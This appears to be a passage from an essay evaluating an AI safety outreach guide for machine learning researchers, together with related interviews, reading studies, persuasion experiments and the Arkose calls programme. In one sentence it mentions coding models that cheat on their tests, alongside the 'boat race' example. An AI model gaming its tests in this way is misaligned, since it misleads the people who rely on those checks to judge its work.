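### Pursuing safety work

The last chapter asks whether the reader would work on the problem. Of the 55 interviewees who gave some answer to this question, 13 were potentially interested. Three others already worked on long-term safety. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities, skills or positions, would need to see examples of the risks in current systems, or were too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit.

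These numbers probably overstate interest among the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the earlier arguments. Of the 50 people with recorded answers about both the alignment argument and safety work, 32% of those who had called the argument valid were interested in safety work or already doing it, compared with 31% of the others.

In July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the conversation had affected them, and 82 replied. Just over half (51%) said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 was among the 13 potentially interested researchers; all had either said no to safety work or had no recorded answer. The numbers are too small to show that stated interest doesn't predict action, and "something new" could mean almost anything, but the result is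 a reason not to assume that researchers who express interest in an interview will act on it.

The reason for staying out that has weakened most since 2022 is the lack of examples in current systems. Researchers then had to rely on cases such as the boat race, but they can now study coding models that cheat on their tests. Many interviewees also assumed that companies, governments or society would keep things under control. Shermohammed and Gates suggested telling them how small and poorly funded the safety community was compared with the one building the systems.

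Wider support for safety research has not settled who should do it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted society to give such research a higher priority. Most of those asked about Russell's problem thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. A researcher with that view does not dispute the guide's arguments, and may need a suitable project, a supervisor or a salary more than another reply to objections.

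## Use in conversations with machine learning researchers, 2023 to 2026

Forwarding a link to a researcher took much less effort from both sides than an interview. Gates thought one-on-one conversations were the best way to tailor the arguments to a person, but found interviewing tiring. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), Gates mentioned a couple of promising candidates to take over some of the interviewing, but no firm arrangement had been made. The guide was a substitute that could reach any number of people without an interviewer.

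Someone about to meet a researcher could also look up the likely objections in the guide and then read in the transcripts how researchers had phrased them. Peter Slattery suggested that advocates such as Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, could refer people to the guide. He asked Trötzmüller and Gates how they imagined people using it and requested examples of the form "person x wants to do y, so they use this", but nobody answered that question in the thread.

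Before the wider release, Trötzmüller and Gates asked in *AI Safety Arguments* whether the first readers would recommend the guide and, if not, why. Besides Slattery, only two readers commented under the post, one to offer congratulations and the other to report the fault on the testing page. Others may have written privately or commented inside the guide.

The next day, Gates announced that the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which had paid for the guide, was closing. It had depended on the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Gates's later forum posts include a talk and an offer of calls for machine learning professionals, but do not announce a wider release.

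### Which introductions researchers liked

The site's resources page drew on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a small pilot study for a larger outreach survey, which Gates published in December 2022. Randomly selected authors from three large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) received about five hours of introductory reading and talks on AI safety, with questions to answer. The 28 who finished scored each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

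Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, which compares how engineers and philosophers think about future systems, came first. Gates's Stanford talk was second, followed by Sam Bowman's appeal to natural language processing researchers, John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment, and Stuart Russell's short essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*. The bottom three were Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research, Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard with deep learning, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power.

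Effective altruists tended to like the bottom three, so sending researchers whatever had convinced the sender would often have been a bad choice. The researchers' written comments help explain why. Many wanted to hear from people who work on AI and to see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction.

The exact ranking is less reliable than the complaints. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would occur about 29% of the time even if researchers liked the two equally. Everyone received the texts in the same order, so an early text could have affected how participants read later ones. The authors' names were visible, and participants may have been polite about Gates's talk because Gates was running the study. Order alone is unlikely to explain the result,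 though, since Gates's talk came second to last in a long session and still did well.

The study did not include the guide, but its results are fairly discouraging for it. The guide's classical arguments rely on thought experiments about systems that did not yet exist, which was one of the readers' complaints. Schulman's text, the closest to the guide in form because it also answers common objections, ranked in the middle.

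A popular text may also fail to change anyone's mind. One commenter pointed out that the better-liked texts were less direct about extinction, and worried that gentle introductions might lead people to work on problems with little bearing on it. Field's reading experiment randomly assigned experts one of four passages, including one from the same Russell essay and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention AGI. The experts found the Russell passage the most convincing, but Field found no clear change in experts' views. Only 87 participants got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

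### Whether the guide puts readers off

Trötzmüller and Gates themselves raised the most serious doubt about the guide. Readers choose from only a few options and then get a lot of text arguing against their choice. The two wondered whether this would create resistance in some readers and do more harm than good. Trötzmüller was also uneasy about the rigour of some replies.

The format does not fit well with the stated aim of helping readers understand their own perspective. A researcher whose doubt is missing from the list may read a rebuttal of something they never said, and even one who finds the right objection does not learn how a well-informed sceptic would defend it. In the retrospective, Gates said the overall goal of the outreach was to get machine learning researchers more interested in alignment, and wanted to count the people who took up alignment research because of it. That goal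 is reasonable, but a guide built to serve it will look like persuasion to a sceptical reader, regardless of the aim stated in its introduction.

The reading study gives some idea of how common resistance might be. Afterwards, two of the 28 researchers seemed actively aggravated with AI alignment, while two seemed highly interested and another six fairly interested. Gates called this ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before expanding the survey. However, the study involved five hours of reading, much more than the guide does, and the guide's readers can stop whenever they like.

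*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) is a closer test of the guide's format, though on a different subject. The experiment gave people rebuttals of the most common arguments against genetically modified food. Some people used a chatbot to choose the arguments that mattered to them, much as readers choose objections in the guide, while others could see all the rebuttals at once. Both groups became much more favourable to genetically modified food than a control group did. The people who started out most hostile changed their views the most, which counts against the fear that opponents would resist the rebuttals. But the experiment found no evidence that choosing arguments was more persuasive than seeing the full list, so the guide's interactivity may save readers time without making its replies more convincing.

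Experiments with AI chatbots suggest the same. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs under varying instructions. Neither telling people in advance that it would try to persuade them nor cutting the conversation from an average of 1,226 words to 588 detectably weakened the effect. The effect fell sharply only when the chatbot had to argue without evidence and reasoned counterargument. If these results carry over to the guide, Trötzmüller's concern about rigour mattered more than the worry about long replies, and the authors could have admitted that they hoped to persuade.

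This result may not carry over completely to AI risk. The evidence strongly favours one side on the safety of approved genetically modified crops or on a typical conspiracy theory, so good rebuttals can be written. AI risk has no comparable consensus, and the guide's intended readers know more about machine learning than most people who would try to persuade them.

### What self-reports can show

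Nearly everyone Gates emailed for the July 2022 follow-up survey replied. Even if all the other interviewees had answered no, the share reporting a lasting effect on their beliefs would have fallen only from 51% to 43%, and the share reporting something new in their work would have fallen only from 15% to 12%.

Missing answers are therefore a minor problem. A larger one is that Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so a researcher who became more sceptical would also have said yes. Respondents also had to judge for themselves what had caused the change, and they gave their answers to the person who had interviewed them. In the months between the interviews and the follow-up, new AI systems had impressed many researchers who never spoke to Gates.

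Arkose, which Gates founded next, relied on the same kind of evidence. In its closing announcement, Arkose reported calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% who filled in a form right after their first call, 78% said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone called. The true share could be as high as 89% if everyone who didn't fill in the form would have said the same.

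The reported speed-up was usually small. Among the first 86 people who replied to Arkose, 62% said the call sped them up by up to three months, and three people reported a significant change of direction. People answered immediately after the call, so these were predictions. Arkose sent another form six months later to find out what they had actually done, but it had received only 12 responses by the time it had made 223 calls. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Not all 223 people had reached the six-month mark, but 12 responses are still too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

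Self-reports show that many people found the calls useful and can help identify individual cases worth checking, but they cannot show how many people would have moved towards safety work anyway. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose emailed responded, and those who agree to discuss AI safety with a stranger are probably unusually open to it already.

Suppose 100 researchers ask for a call, and Arkose calls 50 of them, chosen at random, now and the other 50 after six months. If ten researchers in the first group and six in the second start a safety project during those six months, the calls account for about four projects, even if all ten researchers credit the call. This method is practical for such conversations, since Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a randomized trial of careers calls lasting about an hour.

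Asking people for their views both before and after an event is an easier improvement, because they don't have to remember what they used to think. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimated probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who knew only a little about the arguments raised their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

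There was no comparison group and the second survey was taken the same evening, so some of the rise may have come from social pressure or a passing mood. The difference between newcomers and experts still suggests that the guide, as an introduction, would probably have had the most effect on researchers who had never heard the arguments. There were still many such researchers. Arkose judged that 46% of the professionals it reached by cold email had no prior knowledge of AI safety.

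There are no public figures on how many people opened the guide, finished it or did anything differently afterwards. Gates's retrospective contains follow-up numbers for the interviews and the reading study, but it came out only a day after the guide, and Gates admitted to not having done a proper impact assessment of any of the work. Arkose later published results for its calls but none for the guide. A web page can be worthwhile at a much lower success rate than a conversation, because a call cost Arkose about $1,000 including all expenses, while an extra reader of the guide cost almost nothing. If the guide led one reader in 500 to take up safety research, it might well have been better value than the calls, but the number of readers needed to work this out is not known.

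### Arkose and its closure

Gates had planned to replace the Hub with a narrower organization, Arkose, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Arkose $683,000 in mid-2023. The interview material moved to Arkose's website, but calls became the organization's main activity. They lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one.

The calls covered topics that the guide's last chapter could not. Besides introducing the risks, the caller related safety research to the person's own field and suggested jobs, grants or people to talk to. Arkose often found it useful to stress that safety was a legitimate field, with papers at the top conferences and funding. This matched what the potentially interested interviewees of 2022 had said they needed.

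In mid-2024, Gates left Arkose to become head of community at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, but remained an adviser. Victoria Brook became executive director and took over the calls. People rated the calls about as well as before, with 76% reporting an acceleration compared with 79% under Gates. But the response rate to cold emails fell from 2.9% to 1.7%. Arkose attributed this to having already contacted its most promising leads, and to Brook working from Britain while many of the researchers were in the United States.

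In 2025, Arkose appealed for $200,000 to continue for another year. Several funders had said it was close to meeting their standard, but none of them funded it, and it closed in June. Arkose did not know why they declined, but guessed they feared that poor outreach might put senior researchers off AI safety. Trötzmüller and Gates had much the same worry about their guide. In its earlier funding bid, Arkose had also acknowledged that a single call might not be enough to make researchers change direction in mid-career, and that the field might already have more researchers than it could employ. Since the funders gave little or no feedback, the closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

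### What remains online

Brook's website hosts copies of *Interviews* and of Arkose's *AI Safety Papers*, a list of papers, posts and videos sorted by subject. The interviews page still lists the guide. Unlike the transcripts, which stay readable wherever someone stores them, the guide works only while someone hosts its software, and its last page also depends on the stored answers of earlier visitors.

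The guide's text could have outlasted the software because Stampy's team had permission to reuse it, but there is no public sign that they did. Stampy's AI Safety Info had 280 answers online when its team asked the forum's readers for feedback. According to the announcement, a small team of paid editors had spent three months at a time improving and expanding the material.
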